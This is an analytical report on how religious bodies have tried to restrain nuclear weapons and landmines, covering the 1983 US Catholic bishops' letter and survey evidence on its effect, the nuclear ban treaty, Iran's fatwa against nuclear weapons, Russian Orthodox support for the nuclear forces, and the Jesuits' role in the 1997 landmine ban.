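After the first draft leaked, William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, asked fellow Catholics to press the administration's case on the bishops. Weinberger wrote to Bernardin in September, and in October the diplomat Vernon Walters went to Rome to brief the pope. When the bishops met in November to debate the second draft, Clark sent them a seven-page letter objecting that they had misread American policy and ignored Reagan's proposals for steep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap the draft because it left out the suffering of people under communism.

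Officials persuaded the bishops to acknowledge in the final text the administration's interest in arms control and its stated opposition to targeting civilians. The second acknowledgment mattered more, because the bishops relied on that assurance when they declined to condemn American policy. The committee had also softened its call from "halt" new nuclear weapons to "curb" them. According to Christianity Today, the full conference restored "halt" before approving the letter by 238 votes to 9.

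All this lobbying suggests that the administration expected Catholics to listen to their bishops. That expectation is not evidence that they did.

### What the surveys found

Catholics seemed unlikely to support an attack on the arms race. The political scientist Kenneth Wald notes in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992) that they were the largest denomination in the United States but made up only 1 percent of its conscientious objectors in the two world wars. Devout Catholics had historically been more nationalistic than lax ones. The Vietnam War had already weakened this pattern. *Evidence of Loyalty* (Brady 2025) describes how Catholics' moral arguments over the war helped break up their anticommunist consensus.

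Andrew Greeley, a Catholic priest and sociologist, was the first to measure the effect of the bishops' letter. He used the General Social Survey, whose interviewers asked a new national sample each year whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". The 1983 interviews took place shortly before the bishops approved the letter, and the 1984 interviews nearly a year later. Greeley found that the share of Catholics who answered "too much" rose by 20 points between the two surveys, with no comparable rise among Protestants, who had lived through the same year of news about missiles and the Soviet Union.

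Wald reanalysed the survey with more years of data and also found a sharp but short-lived Catholic reaction against military spending. It was strongest among Catholics with close ties to their church, whom a bishop would be most likely to reach. Wald then checked whether Catholics had become more liberal in general. Their views on other kinds of government spending barely moved, which makes the bishops' letter a more plausible cause.

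Gallup's occasional polls on military spending support Wald's finding that the change did not last.

| Period | Survey | Catholics compared with Protestants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | Gallup | About 5 points likelier to say the country spent too much on defence |
| 1984 | General Social Survey | A clear gap, after a 20-point rise among Catholics in one year |
| 1985 | Gallup | 5 points likelier to say the country spent too much on defence |

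By Gallup's figures, the letter's lasting effect was roughly zero. The 1984 row comes from a different survey with a different question, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

### How far to trust the 20 points

The survey question was a poor match for the letter. The bishops wrote mainly about nuclear weapons, while the interviewers asked about all military spending. Wald defends using the question because military spending includes nuclear weapons and the bishops also wanted cuts in other weapons. But if a Catholic came to oppose a first nuclear strike and still wanted a larger army, the survey would not detect that change.

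In 1984 the survey's designers also began testing different wordings, and asked only about a third of the sample the old question. They asked another third about "national defense" and the rest about "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only the answers to the old wording. The survey covered about 1,500 people that year, and about a quarter of Americans were Catholic, so his 1984 figure probably rests on some 120 Catholics. With so few, the true rise could be anywhere between roughly 10 and 30 points.

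Wald therefore added the people who heard the "national defense" version, because their answers as a whole matched those to the old question. This changed the percentages only slightly. Two other researchers, Henry Kenski and William Lockwood, analysed the versions separately and found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only on the old wording. They concluded that the wording caused the difference and that the two groups held much the same views on defence spending. Wald replied that the old question was better because it was more specific. His reply is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his decision to treat two of the versions as interchangeable.

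The comparison may also understate the letter's effect, because the first survey came late. By the spring of 1983, Time had put the bishops on its cover and Untener's 18,000 copies were in circulation, so some Catholics had probably changed their minds before the first interviews.

The survey also drew new people each year, so it could not show which individuals had changed their minds. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, had better data on a later case, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change. They used a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, from before and after the encyclical. They concluded that the encyclical had shifted the views of Catholics who regularly attend church, partly by changing their beliefs about the facts and partly by making them see climate change as a moral matter. Nobody ran such a panel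 around the 1983 letter. Three years after publishing it, the bishops' conference had not commissioned any survey of its effect.

### Why the effect faded

Few Catholics heard about the letter in church. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners had heard about it from the pulpit. The national conference mailed out information about the letter but gave parishes no programme for discussing it. In a 1989 survey on political subjects, only 28 percent of Catholics said they had heard their pastor discuss nuclear disarmament, the lowest figure for any of six issues and about the same as among Protestants. More than 70 percent had heard about abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour.

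By 1987 fewer than a third of Catholics volunteered that they knew of the letter. If only a third had known of it in 1984, then for the letter to have caused the 20-point change, about 60 percent of them would have had to change their answer because of it, which is not believable. More Catholics had presumably heard of the letter when it was in the news. Wald also suggests that its ideas may have reached people who never learned where they came from. Otherwise, some of the 20 points must have had another cause.

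Tamney and Johnson (1985), in *Christianity and the Nuclear Issue*, surveyed 393 people around Muncie, Indiana. Catholics were more likely than Protestants to want the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. People who knew that their church leaders had supported a freeze were also more likely to want one, even after Tamney and Johnson allowed for nonreligious differences. But those who already favoured a freeze may have been more likely to notice that their leaders agreed.

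An experiment can separate the influence of a message from that of its author by giving people the same message and telling only some of them who wrote it. Bruce McKeown and James Carlson published an experiment on the influence of religious leaders in 1987. Wald reads it, together with the Muncie study, as evidence that knowing the message came from the bishops made people neither more nor less likely to accept it. If he is right, the bishops helped by getting a set of arguments into the newspapers, and their office did little to make those arguments more persuasive.

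Many Catholics may not have needed persuading. U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988) reports that 70 to 84 percent of Catholics supported a nuclear freeze in Gallup polls from 1982 to 1984, a higher share than in any other religious group. The writer Jim Castelli credited the bishops' letter with the 92 percent support that a University of Notre Dame study found in 1983, but that study focused on parish life, so it probably reached more committed Catholics than Gallup did. The magazine concluded that Catholics accepted the letter because it matched what they already thought.

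### The freeze and its opponents

The freeze had become popular before the bishops finished writing. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Archbishop James Hickey of Washington backed a freeze resolution in Congress, according to a March 1982 clipping held by the Reagan Library (2021). In autumn 1982 a freeze was on the ballot in ten states and 37 cities and counties, where about 30 percent of the country's voters lived, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Of the ten states, only Arizona voted against it. The votes had no legal force. New Jersey's, for instance, only required a state official to send the result to the president and Congress.

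Protestant leaders had campaigned against nuclear weapons longer than the Catholic bishops had. Jewish organisations were mostly reluctant to get involved, according to *Churches and nuclear deterrence*, a Foreign Affairs article. Rabbi Balfour Brickner, an activist in Reform Judaism, was an exception. He complained to Time that the Catholics had left others to "carry the ball alone for too long", but welcomed them.

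Reagan sought support from a different religious audience. On 8 March 1983, in Orlando, he told the National Association of Evangelicals that a nuclear freeze would be "a very dangerous fraud", since it would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up. He asked the ministers not to treat the two sides as equally at fault and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

The association commissioned a Gallup poll two months later, and Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* gives the results. Sixty percent of evangelicals favoured an immediate, verifiable freeze by both countries, and 18 percent opposed it. Among everyone else, 75 percent were in favour and 16 percent against. Only 41 percent of evangelicals approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms, compared with 43 percent of the general public.

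These figures don't show that the speech failed, because there were no earlier polls of evangelicals on the subject to compare them with. A third of evangelicals had no opinion on Reagan's handling of the issue. Seventy-six percent doubted that the Soviets would ever allow inspectors in, so many who supported a verifiable freeze probably thought it would never happen. More than half thought falling behind the Soviet Union was a greater danger than continuing the arms race, which was close to Reagan's argument. The association took no position on the freeze, and its Washington director said after the poll that evangelical leaders were unlikely to take one.

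### Did the letter change American policy?

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops approved their letter. The House had been debating the resolution since March, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced the vote. A similar resolution had failed by two votes the previous August, before the Democrats gained 26 seats. The Senate blocked the 1983 resolution in October.

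Congress also went against the bishops within weeks. Their second draft had criticised the MX, a large new missile that they thought would speed up the arms race, but both houses released money for it in late May. Congress later limited the number of MX missiles, but mainly because members doubted that the military could protect the missiles from attack.

The bishops wanted public resistance to talk of "winnable" nuclear wars, and Reagan's language did change. He first said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address in April 1982, two months before the bishops' first draft, and by 1984 he was repeating it regularly. The freeze movement, in which the bishops had a part, is a more likely cause of the change.

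U.S. Catholic suggested in 1988 that the letter may have helped bring about the treaty in which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev abolished their ground-launched medium-range missiles. This is unlikely, because Reagan had already proposed abolishing those missiles in 1981. The Soviets walked out of the talks six months after the bishops published their letter and returned in 1985, the year Gorbachev took power.

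The most specific trace of the bishops' arguments inside the government is in the origins of the missile defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy and a Catholic, was uneasy about relying on retaliation, and the historian Donald Baucom connects his unease to the bishops' debate. In February 1983 Watkins and the other military chiefs suggested to Reagan that it would be better to protect Americans than to avenge them. Reagan announced the research programme the next month. He had been interested in the idea for years and other advisers were urging it on him, so Watkins probably affected the timing more than the decision. In their 1988 follow-up report, the bishops opposed deploying the system.

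Some officers feared that the campaigns would directly affect Catholic troops. *More Harm Than Good*, a January 1983 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, asked what a Catholic submarine captain should think when his church told him his job was immoral. Davidson (1983), in *Religious Strategists*, describes Army staff who wondered whether Catholic soldiers would obey nuclear orders. No wave of refusals followed, and the bishops had not asked for one. They urged service members to look for peaceful alternatives and to plan for as few civilian deaths as possible.

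### The Netherlands and England

Dutch churches founded the Interchurch Peace Council in 1966. In 1977 it began a campaign to rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with the Netherlands. Its several hundred local groups, many of them based in parishes, gave it weekly contact with churchgoers, which the American bishops' letter lacked.

The council's great test came in December 1979, when NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in five European countries, including 48 in the Netherlands. In a country of 14 million people, the council helped organise a demonstration of about 400,000 in Amsterdam in 1981 and another of about 550,000 in The Hague in 1983. The Christian Democrats, who led the government for most of this period, depended on churchgoing voters, and some of their members of parliament opposed the missiles. Dutch governments put off the decision for six years. They agreed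 to take the missiles in November 1985, but the treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev abolished them before any reached the Netherlands.

Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium all received their missiles. Many church members also joined enormous protests in West Germany, but its governing Christian Democrats were much more united behind the missiles. The council's influence therefore seems to have come through a party that needed to keep its religious voters. The Dutch Labour Party and the trade unions also opposed the missiles. The council did not achieve its original aim, because the American nuclear bombs already in the Netherlands stayed there.

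In England the argument took place inside the church. A working party under John Baker, the Bishop of Salisbury, published *The Church and the Bomb* in October 1982. It recommended that Britain give up its own nuclear weapons even if no other country did. The Church of England's General Synod debated the proposal on live television in February 1983 and rejected it by 338 votes to 100. Robert Runcie, the Archbishop of Canterbury, argued that disarming alone would weaken the West's position in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

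Miller-Winder's *Christian Denominations and the Nuclear Issue 1945-1985* explains the positions churches took on nuclear weapons in five countries, including Britain, by the pressures and constraints they faced. One constraint on the Church of England was its breadth, since it was the country's official church and its members voted for every party. Most British people also opposed Britain disarming alone. In June 1983 the Labour Party fought a general election on a promise to give up Britain's nuclear weapons and lost badly. The church's synod did support a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, as the American bishops did three months after the synod, but NATO kept the option.

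## Have religious bodies restrained states that have or want nuclear weapons?

The church campaigns of the 1980s tried to persuade governments that owned nuclear weapons or had agreed to host American ones. In the 2010s religious bodies joined an effort to have countries without nuclear weapons outlaw them first, in the hope that the ban would make the weapons shameful. A UN conference in New York adopted the resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

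Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons promise not to develop, test, make, possess, host, use or threaten to use them. The ban on threats rules out deterrence, which the American Catholic bishops had conditionally accepted in 1983.

### What religious bodies did in the talks

The Holy See took part as a state and cast one of the 122 votes. In a message to the conference, Pope Francis doubted that nuclear deterrence was an answer to terrorism, cyberattacks or poverty, and asked how long stability based on fear could last.

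Other religious bodies had no vote. Dennis (2018), in *Harnessing the Power of Faith to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, describes them addressing the conference, holding prayer vigils, meeting delegations and urging their own governments to attend. Marie Dennis was describing her own side's work, as she was then a co-president of Pax Christi International. Soka Gakkai International, which had campaigned for abolition alongside the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) for a decade, spoke in the first week. In June a speaker for the World Council of Churches asked for stronger humanitarian and environmental language in the preamble, to support duties toward victims. The final treaty obliges members to help victims and clean up contaminated land, but several governments and secular campaigners also wanted this.

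Much of this work was not recognisably religious. Linnet Ng'ayu, a Kenyan lawyer at the African Council of Religious Leaders, gave a statement for ICAN on the preamble that did not appeal to faith. The president of Pax Christi's branch in the Philippines told an interviewer that she avoided talking explicitly about faith with diplomats. In John Evans's view, religious critics of genetic engineering lost much of their force by putting their arguments in secular terms. Religious opponents of nuclear weapons lost less by doing so, because the laws of war already forbid the massacre of civilians.

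*Interview with Linnet Ng'ayu* (Wilson Center, 2024) describes how senior clerics and Red Cross staff went together to see ministers in countries including Mali, Senegal, Benin and Zambia. Officials often asked why they should care, since no African state had nuclear weapons and the continent had already declared itself free of them in the Treaty of Pelindaba. The campaigners answered with research on what a distant nuclear war would do to the climate and to food supplies. They avoided the subject of uranium mining, and they had to distinguish nuclear weapons from nuclear energy, which several governments wanted. According to Ng'ayu, nuclear-armed states also pressed African governments to stay out of the talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and then not to vote for it. By her count, 42 African states voted for it anyway.

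Ng'ayu gives religious leaders some of the credit for the decisions of Benin and the Seychelles to ratify. She is judging her own lobbying, and it would take an official's account to confirm her claim. She also acknowledged that visits to the East African Community, a regional bloc, produced no results, and that Kenya, which the council had hoped would lead the region, had still not joined by the time of the interview.

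The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons names "religious leaders" among those who have worked to eliminate nuclear weapons, along with the Red Cross, members of parliament, academics and survivors of the atomic bombings. No other disarmament treaty mentions religious leaders in this way. The phrase partly acknowledges decades of work, but it also has a legal use. Since 1899 the laws of war have appealed to the "public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers, and the same sentence of the preamble treats the call for abolition as evidence of that conscience. Drafters who wanted to show that the public conscience condemned nuclear weapons therefore had good reason to mention clergy. The acknowledgement does not show that religious leaders changed any of the treaty's articles.

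### Does a ban matter if the nuclear powers ignore it?

When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, 75 countries had joined and another 26 had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The members include South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, as well as Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Kazakhstan. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

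The conference ended on 4 December. Its members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The mechanism is voluntary, and members also made a plan to recruit more countries, according to ICAN's summary in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). In the declaration, members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), but neither the declaration nor the decisions oblige nuclear-armed states to do anything.

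Supporters think the treaty can matter even if the nuclear powers don't join, because it changes what is considered respectable, which in time affects people those powers depend on. Their model was the landmine treaty, which several military powers also refused to sign. In Christian Today's *Christians unite to back historic UN treaty banning nuclear weapons*, Tim Wallis of Quakers in Britain called the treaty a step toward stigmatising nuclear weapons, and Richard Frazer of the Church of Scotland predicted that it would make possessing them "morally and practically more difficult". Zengarini's *Tomasi* reports that Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a former Holy See diplomat, expected the new norms to drive later negotiations.

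Stigma can affect weapons makers through their finances. A company that makes missiles needs banks and shareholders, and Dennis wanted churches and their universities to sell their shares in such companies. Early in 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether an international treaty aimed to eliminate it. The Dutch government had voted against the treaty banning nuclear weapons six months earlier.

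The United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they would never join the treaty and that it did not change their legal obligations. They argued that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. Critics add that stigma works unevenly. Campaigners can embarrass a British bank or a Dutch minister, but they have little hope of shaming North Korea's generals, who do not answer to voters, so a successful campaign might disarm only the democracies. The treaty's members also gave up no weapons by joining.

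So far the record favours the critics. Sweden voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 but declined to sign it, and in 2024 it joined NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced. The president of the UN General Assembly told the review conference that the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads would probably grow. Supporters can fairly blame Russia's invasion of Ukraine for much of this. They can also say that stigma takes decades to have an effect, though that makes their theory very hard to test.

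The treaty has probably affected some investors, but there is no good evidence that it has restrained a nuclear-armed state. Dennis herself wrote in 2018 that moral arguments would not move those governments until religious bodies built support among ordinary people in the nuclear countries. Few American parishes had tried this after the bishops' 1983 letter. The *Joint Interfaith Statement to the Third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) had about a hundred endorsers, including Islamic Relief Worldwide and the World Council of Churches, but statements like it mostly reach diplomats who already agree.

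### Iran's ruling against the bomb

Iran voted for the ban treaty in 2017 but did not sign it. Its officials instead cited a fatwa, or religious ruling, by Ali Khamenei, the Shia jurist who was supreme leader from 1989. In 2005 they told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, that the fatwa forbade the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons.

Khamenei's best-known text on nuclear weapons is a message that his adviser Ali Akbar Velayati read to a disarmament conference in Tehran on 17 April 2010. Iran then circulated it at the UN in *Identical letters dated 20 April 2010* (United Nations, 2010). The message called nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a grave threat to humanity and recalled that Iranians had been victims of chemical weapons, but it declared only the use of such weapons *haram*, or religiously forbidden. Israel Hayom's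 *Khamenei says building, using nuclear bomb forbidden under Islam* (2019) quotes him as telling scientists that building and stockpiling nuclear bombs was "wrong" and that using them was haram.

The difference in wording may matter because haram, unlike "wrong", is a technical term for the strongest prohibition in Islamic law. A strict reader could conclude that Iran is allowed to build a bomb as long as it never uses one. That reading would resemble Rabbi Michael Broyde's position on nuclear threats.

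The ruling's legal standing was also unclear. A fatwa binds only a jurist's own followers, but the supreme leader can also issue a governance ruling, which binds every state institution and which no court can review, according to JURIST's *The Supreme Leader’s Word as Law* (2025). Sceptics doubt that the nuclear ban was either. Middle East Forum's *Has Iran Cancelled Khamenei’s Supposed Fatwa Against Nuclear Weapons?* calls the 2010 message a statement, not a ruling on Islamic law. While Khamenei lived, this probably made little practical difference, because he commanded the armed forces and officials could hardly build a bomb against his stated wishes. Iran had also already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

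### Did the ruling hold Iran back?

American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in March 2025 they were still telling Congress that Khamenei had not reauthorised it. Iran learned to enrich uranium during those years, so it held back from a weapon that was coming within its reach. Defenders of the fatwa also point to the war of 1980–88, when Iraq killed thousands of Iranians with gas and Iran did not retaliate on any comparable scale. Iran later admitted that it had developed the ability to make chemical weapons during that war, which fits a rule against using them better than a rule against building them.

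There are several reasons to doubt that the fatwa restrained Iran. Khamenei had been supreme leader for 14 years when the weapons programme stopped, so he had either approved it or tolerated it. The programme stopped in the year the United States invaded Iraq, soon after the exposure of a secret Iranian enrichment plant. Fear of attack explains that timing at least as well as religious objection. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, far beyond what a power station needs and close to weapons grade. The ruling was also useful in negotiations. President Barack Obama and his secretary of state, John Kerry, both cited it while seeking a nuclear agreement with Iran.

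These explanations are compatible. Khamenei may have given up the bomb for strategic reasons and then found that his public ruling made it awkward to change course. ScheerPost's *The Bomb and the Ayatollah* (2026) argues that even an ambiguous ban from a country's highest jurist makes a later reversal harder. Showing that religion did more than this would require a case in which Khamenei had a strong military reason to want a bomb and still refused.

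The nearest thing to such a moment came in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Many Iranian politicians said afterwards that only a bomb would protect the country, and Khamenei did not publicly withdraw his ruling against nuclear weapons. But Iran's enrichment plants were badly damaged and foreign intelligence services were watching closely, so starting to build a weapon would have been extremely dangerous, and even a leader with no religious objection might have waited.

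### After Khamenei

An air strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, the day Iran's war with the United States and Israel began, according to DW. Within days, writers disagreed about whether his fatwa against nuclear weapons had ended with his death. Nasrawi (2026) argued in *By killing Khamenei, the US/Israel killed his ban on nukes* that it had, because Shia Muslims should follow a living jurist. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa die with him* (2026) reported that many scholars thought his death did not automatically cancel the ruling, but left his successor to judge whether it still applied.

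Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Mojtaba's first message did not mention the fatwa, according to Shabtab News' *What Happens to Khamenei's Nuclear Fatwa After His Death* (2026). He has a weaker religious claim to settle the question than his father had. Rasanah's *The Implications of Mojtaba Khamenei’s Selection as Iran’s New Supreme Leader* notes that people often refer to him by an intermediate clerical title, and that he owes his position more to the political and security elite than to his learning. He has not appeared in public since the strike. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, cites former intelligence figures who think the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, may now dominate the main decisions.

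State media were still praising the fatwa in July 2026, as in Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026). On 30 October a leading Tehran cleric, Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, called revising the nuclear doctrine "a national demand" in a Friday sermon. Khosro Isfahani, in *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (2026), interprets the sermon as a step toward a bomb. He opposes the Iranian government and wants more strikes on it, which is a reason for caution about his forecast, but he is right that the supreme leader appoints Friday preachers. Three weeks after the sermon, a senior general said that Islamic rulings on nuclear weapons could change, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*.

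On 7 December Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, told the American commentator Tucker Carlson that the fatwa no longer existed. He added that an agreement with Washington could still ensure that Iran never built a nuclear weapon, according to the Gujarati newspaper Akila News (2026). Iranian diplomats had long cited the fatwa as a reason to trust Iran, but Araghchi was now using its absence to argue for a deal.

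Khamenei had also limited the range of Iran's missiles to 2,000 kilometres, for non-religious reasons. According to Isfahani, that limit no longer holds either. In March Iran fired two missiles toward a base about 4,000 kilometres away, though it denied doing so, and in October Mojtaba Khamenei's office published an order to answer threats with "no geographical limit". The religious and secular limits both ended within the same year, which suggests that both had depended on one man's authority and on peace. Nobody outside Iran can say whether it is now building a weapon. Arete News reports that international inspectors can no longer account for its enriched uranium.

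### The Russian Orthodox Church and the nuclear forces

In May 1982 the Russian Orthodox Church hosted a large conference in Moscow on saving "the sacred gift of life" from nuclear catastrophe. The American evangelist Billy Graham attended. The Soviet government was then campaigning against new American missiles in Europe, and the church needed the government's approval to hold the conference.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the nuclear scientists needed help. The state often failed to pay them, and in October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of the two main weapons laboratories, killed himself. The church was recovering its property and looking for a public role. Sarov, which had both a weapons laboratory and Saint Seraphim's monastery, was a natural place for the scientists and the church to meet. The political scientist Dmitry Adamsky, who has written the fullest history of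 the relationship, describes clergy lobbying for the laboratories and encouraging their staff to see their work as sacred. The church is much less likely to have saved the arsenal, because every Russian government since 1991 has regarded nuclear weapons as the country's last defence and would have kept them without the church's encouragement.

The alliance has since become routine. Saint Barbara is the patron of the land-based missile forces, whose anniversary falls on her feast day. Priests have sprinkled holy water on missile launchers and submarines, and the larger bases have churches. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin told journalists that Russia's traditional faiths and its nuclear shield both strengthened the state.

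Some clergy objected to the blessings. In 2019 a church commission on canon law proposed that priests stop blessing weapons of mass destruction, and early in 2020 the church published a draft for public comment. The drafters argued that Orthodox priests traditionally bless soldiers who defend their country, and that the rite does not suit weapons able to kill an indefinite number of people. This is close to the just war rule of discrimination, though they applied it only to blessings. They did not address whether Russia should own the weapons, or whether an officer could launch one in good conscience.

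Even this modest proposal met resistance from Vsevolod Chaplin, a priest who had been the church's best-known spokesman. He argued that only nuclear weapons protected Russia from enslavement by the West. The church had still not adopted the draft when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the war made the proposal harder to argue for. In 2023 a church court defrocked the Moscow priest Ioann Koval for praying for peace instead of victory when he read Patriarch Kirill's prayer. In March 2024 a council that Kirill heads declared the invasion a "holy war".

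The Russian Orthodox Church also belongs to the World Council of Churches, which supports the ban treaty. The council can speak for its members at a conference in New York, but it cannot make the Russian church agree.

### Independence and acceptance

Two conditions explain most of the difference between these cases: whether a religious body can oppose its government without losing its money, property or freedom, and whether the people who control the weapons accept its authority or at least need its followers' support.

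No nuclear-armed government can dismiss the leaders of the Holy See or the World Council of Churches. This independence lets them call the weapons immoral, but it also lets those governments ignore them. The Russian church has close access to the officers and scientists in charge of the weapons, and it keeps that access by supporting them. Its position on nuclear weapons has followed the state's since Soviet times. As Iran's ruler, Khamenei could ban nuclear weapons without having to persuade the country's rulers. But nobody outside the government could hold him or his successor to the ban, and it ended less than a year after his death.

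The Dutch churches of the 1980s came nearest to meeting both conditions, because they were free to oppose the government and the Christian Democrats needed their members' votes. In Iran the best candidates are the other senior jurists, who have their own followers and collect religious dues from them. WikiShia's *Fatwa on the prohibition of production and using nuclear weapons* presents the ban as one that other senior jurists share. If one of them publicly told his followers not to work on a bomb that the government had decided to build, that would test religious restraint better than Khamenei's ruling did.

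## What did religious groups add to the campaign against landmines?

Campaigners for a nuclear ban in the 2010s modeled it on the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines. Religious bodies had a better chance of success against landmines than against nuclear weapons, because few governments thought their survival depended on mines, and church workers in poor countries had cared for people who stepped on them.

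### Why a mine is indiscriminate

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that soldiers lay on or just under the ground and that the victim sets off. Many types explode under a weight of 5 to 15 kilograms, so a small child can trigger one. The blast usually destroys the foot and drives soil and bone into the leg, which surgeons often have to amputate higher up. Other types have a tripwire and throw out metal fragments. Anti-tank mines need far more than a person's weight to set them off, and the 1997 treaty does not forbid them (Nagaland Post, 2026).

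Critics argued that landmines break the just war rule of discrimination even when the soldiers who lay them aren't deliberately attacking civilians. Archbishop Theodore McCarrick gave the usual reason in the U.S. Catholic Conference's *Statement on Launch of the Catholic Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1997): mines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, or peacetime from war. A rifleman who sees a farmer can hold his fire, but a soldier who has laid a mine can't stop it from exploding when a farmer steps on it. Opponents of autonomous weapons now make a similar complaint about machines that select their own targets.

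Careful armies say they fence, mark and map their minefields to keep civilians out, but this takes discipline that few forces in Cambodia or Angola showed. Some also use mines that destroy themselves after a set time. If the mechanism works, it answers the objection that mines keep killing in peacetime, but a mine that lasts 30 days can still kill a farmer during those 30 days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross argued against landmines on grounds of proportionality. Its surgeons reported in medical journals that the number of amputees was growing. Its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, told diplomats that mines had too little military value to justify the harm they did.

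### A treaty outside the usual forum

A UN convention had restricted the use of mines since 1980. In 1993 France called for a conference to review the convention. The conference worked by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. On 3 May 1996 the delegates adopted tighter rules on using and transferring mines, and Canada offered to host a meeting of governments that wanted to go further.

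That meeting took place in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the other governments to negotiate a ban and sign it by the end of 1997. Even those in favour were "horrified", Jody Williams wrote in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999). She coordinated the campaign (the ICBL), an alliance of charities and pressure groups that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with her.

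Austria wrote a draft treaty and revised it after meetings in Vienna and Bonn (Valcárcel Silvela, 2024, *Unorthodox and Historic*). In Bonn, some governments wanted detailed inspections, while others thought a clear prohibition mattered more. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration that called for a total ban and made Austria's draft the basis for negotiation. Only governments that accepted this approach could negotiate the final text in Oslo in September. Because disagreements there could be settled by vote, a government that opposed the ban could stay away or be outvoted, but it could not prevent the others from adopting it.

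The Oslo conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December. It came into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 countries had ratified it. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, to destroy the ones they have and to clear their minefields. The process was quick and produced a strict treaty, but China, Russia and the United States did not join.

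### Jesuits, monks and survivors

The Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, founded the Jesuit Refugee Service in 1980. Its staff were soon working in camps on the Thai-Cambodian border among people who had fled war and the Khmer Rouge. Pierre Ceyrac, a French Jesuit who worked there until 1993, counted 225,000 refugees, including 200,000 Buddhists and 5,000 Christians. Many of the refugees had lost limbs to mines.

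When the refugees went home in the early 1990s, some of the Jesuits and nuns went with them. They opened a wheelchair workshop and a training school, the Center of the Dove, for people from all four factions in the Cambodian war. Denise Coghlan, an Australian nun who helped found the service's Cambodian branch, remembers a sculpture teacher telling a student that he had probably laid the mine that blew off the teacher's leg. Four former soldiers at the school wrote an open letter that said they had laid the mines that maimed one another and begged the world to stop making mines.

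In 1994 Coghlan asked the Jesuit Refugee Service's international director to support a ban. At a meeting in Rome, the head of the Jesuits, Peter-Hans Kolvenbach, then committed the whole order to the campaign. The service promised to make sure that injured people could speak for themselves, work through national campaigns, have Jesuit scholars study the ethics of mines, and keep helping survivors.

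Its most distinctive contribution was to put survivors in front of powerful people. Tun Channareth, one of the four letter-writers, had laid mines himself, so diplomats could hardly dismiss him as naive about war. He asked Pope John Paul II to support the ban, and the pope did. In December 1997 Channareth went on stage in Oslo in his wheelchair to accept the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf.

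Two secular organisations, Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German charity Medico International, began calling for a ban on landmines in 1991, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) started formally in October 1992. Amaya Valcárcel Silvela, who works for the Jesuit Refugee Service, places one of its priests at the start of the campaign, but the dates do not quite support this. The Jesuits joined about two years after the formal start, around the time that, by her own account, membership passed 350 organisations. The service did help found the Cambodian national campaign, which had a seat on the ICBL's steering committee by 1998.

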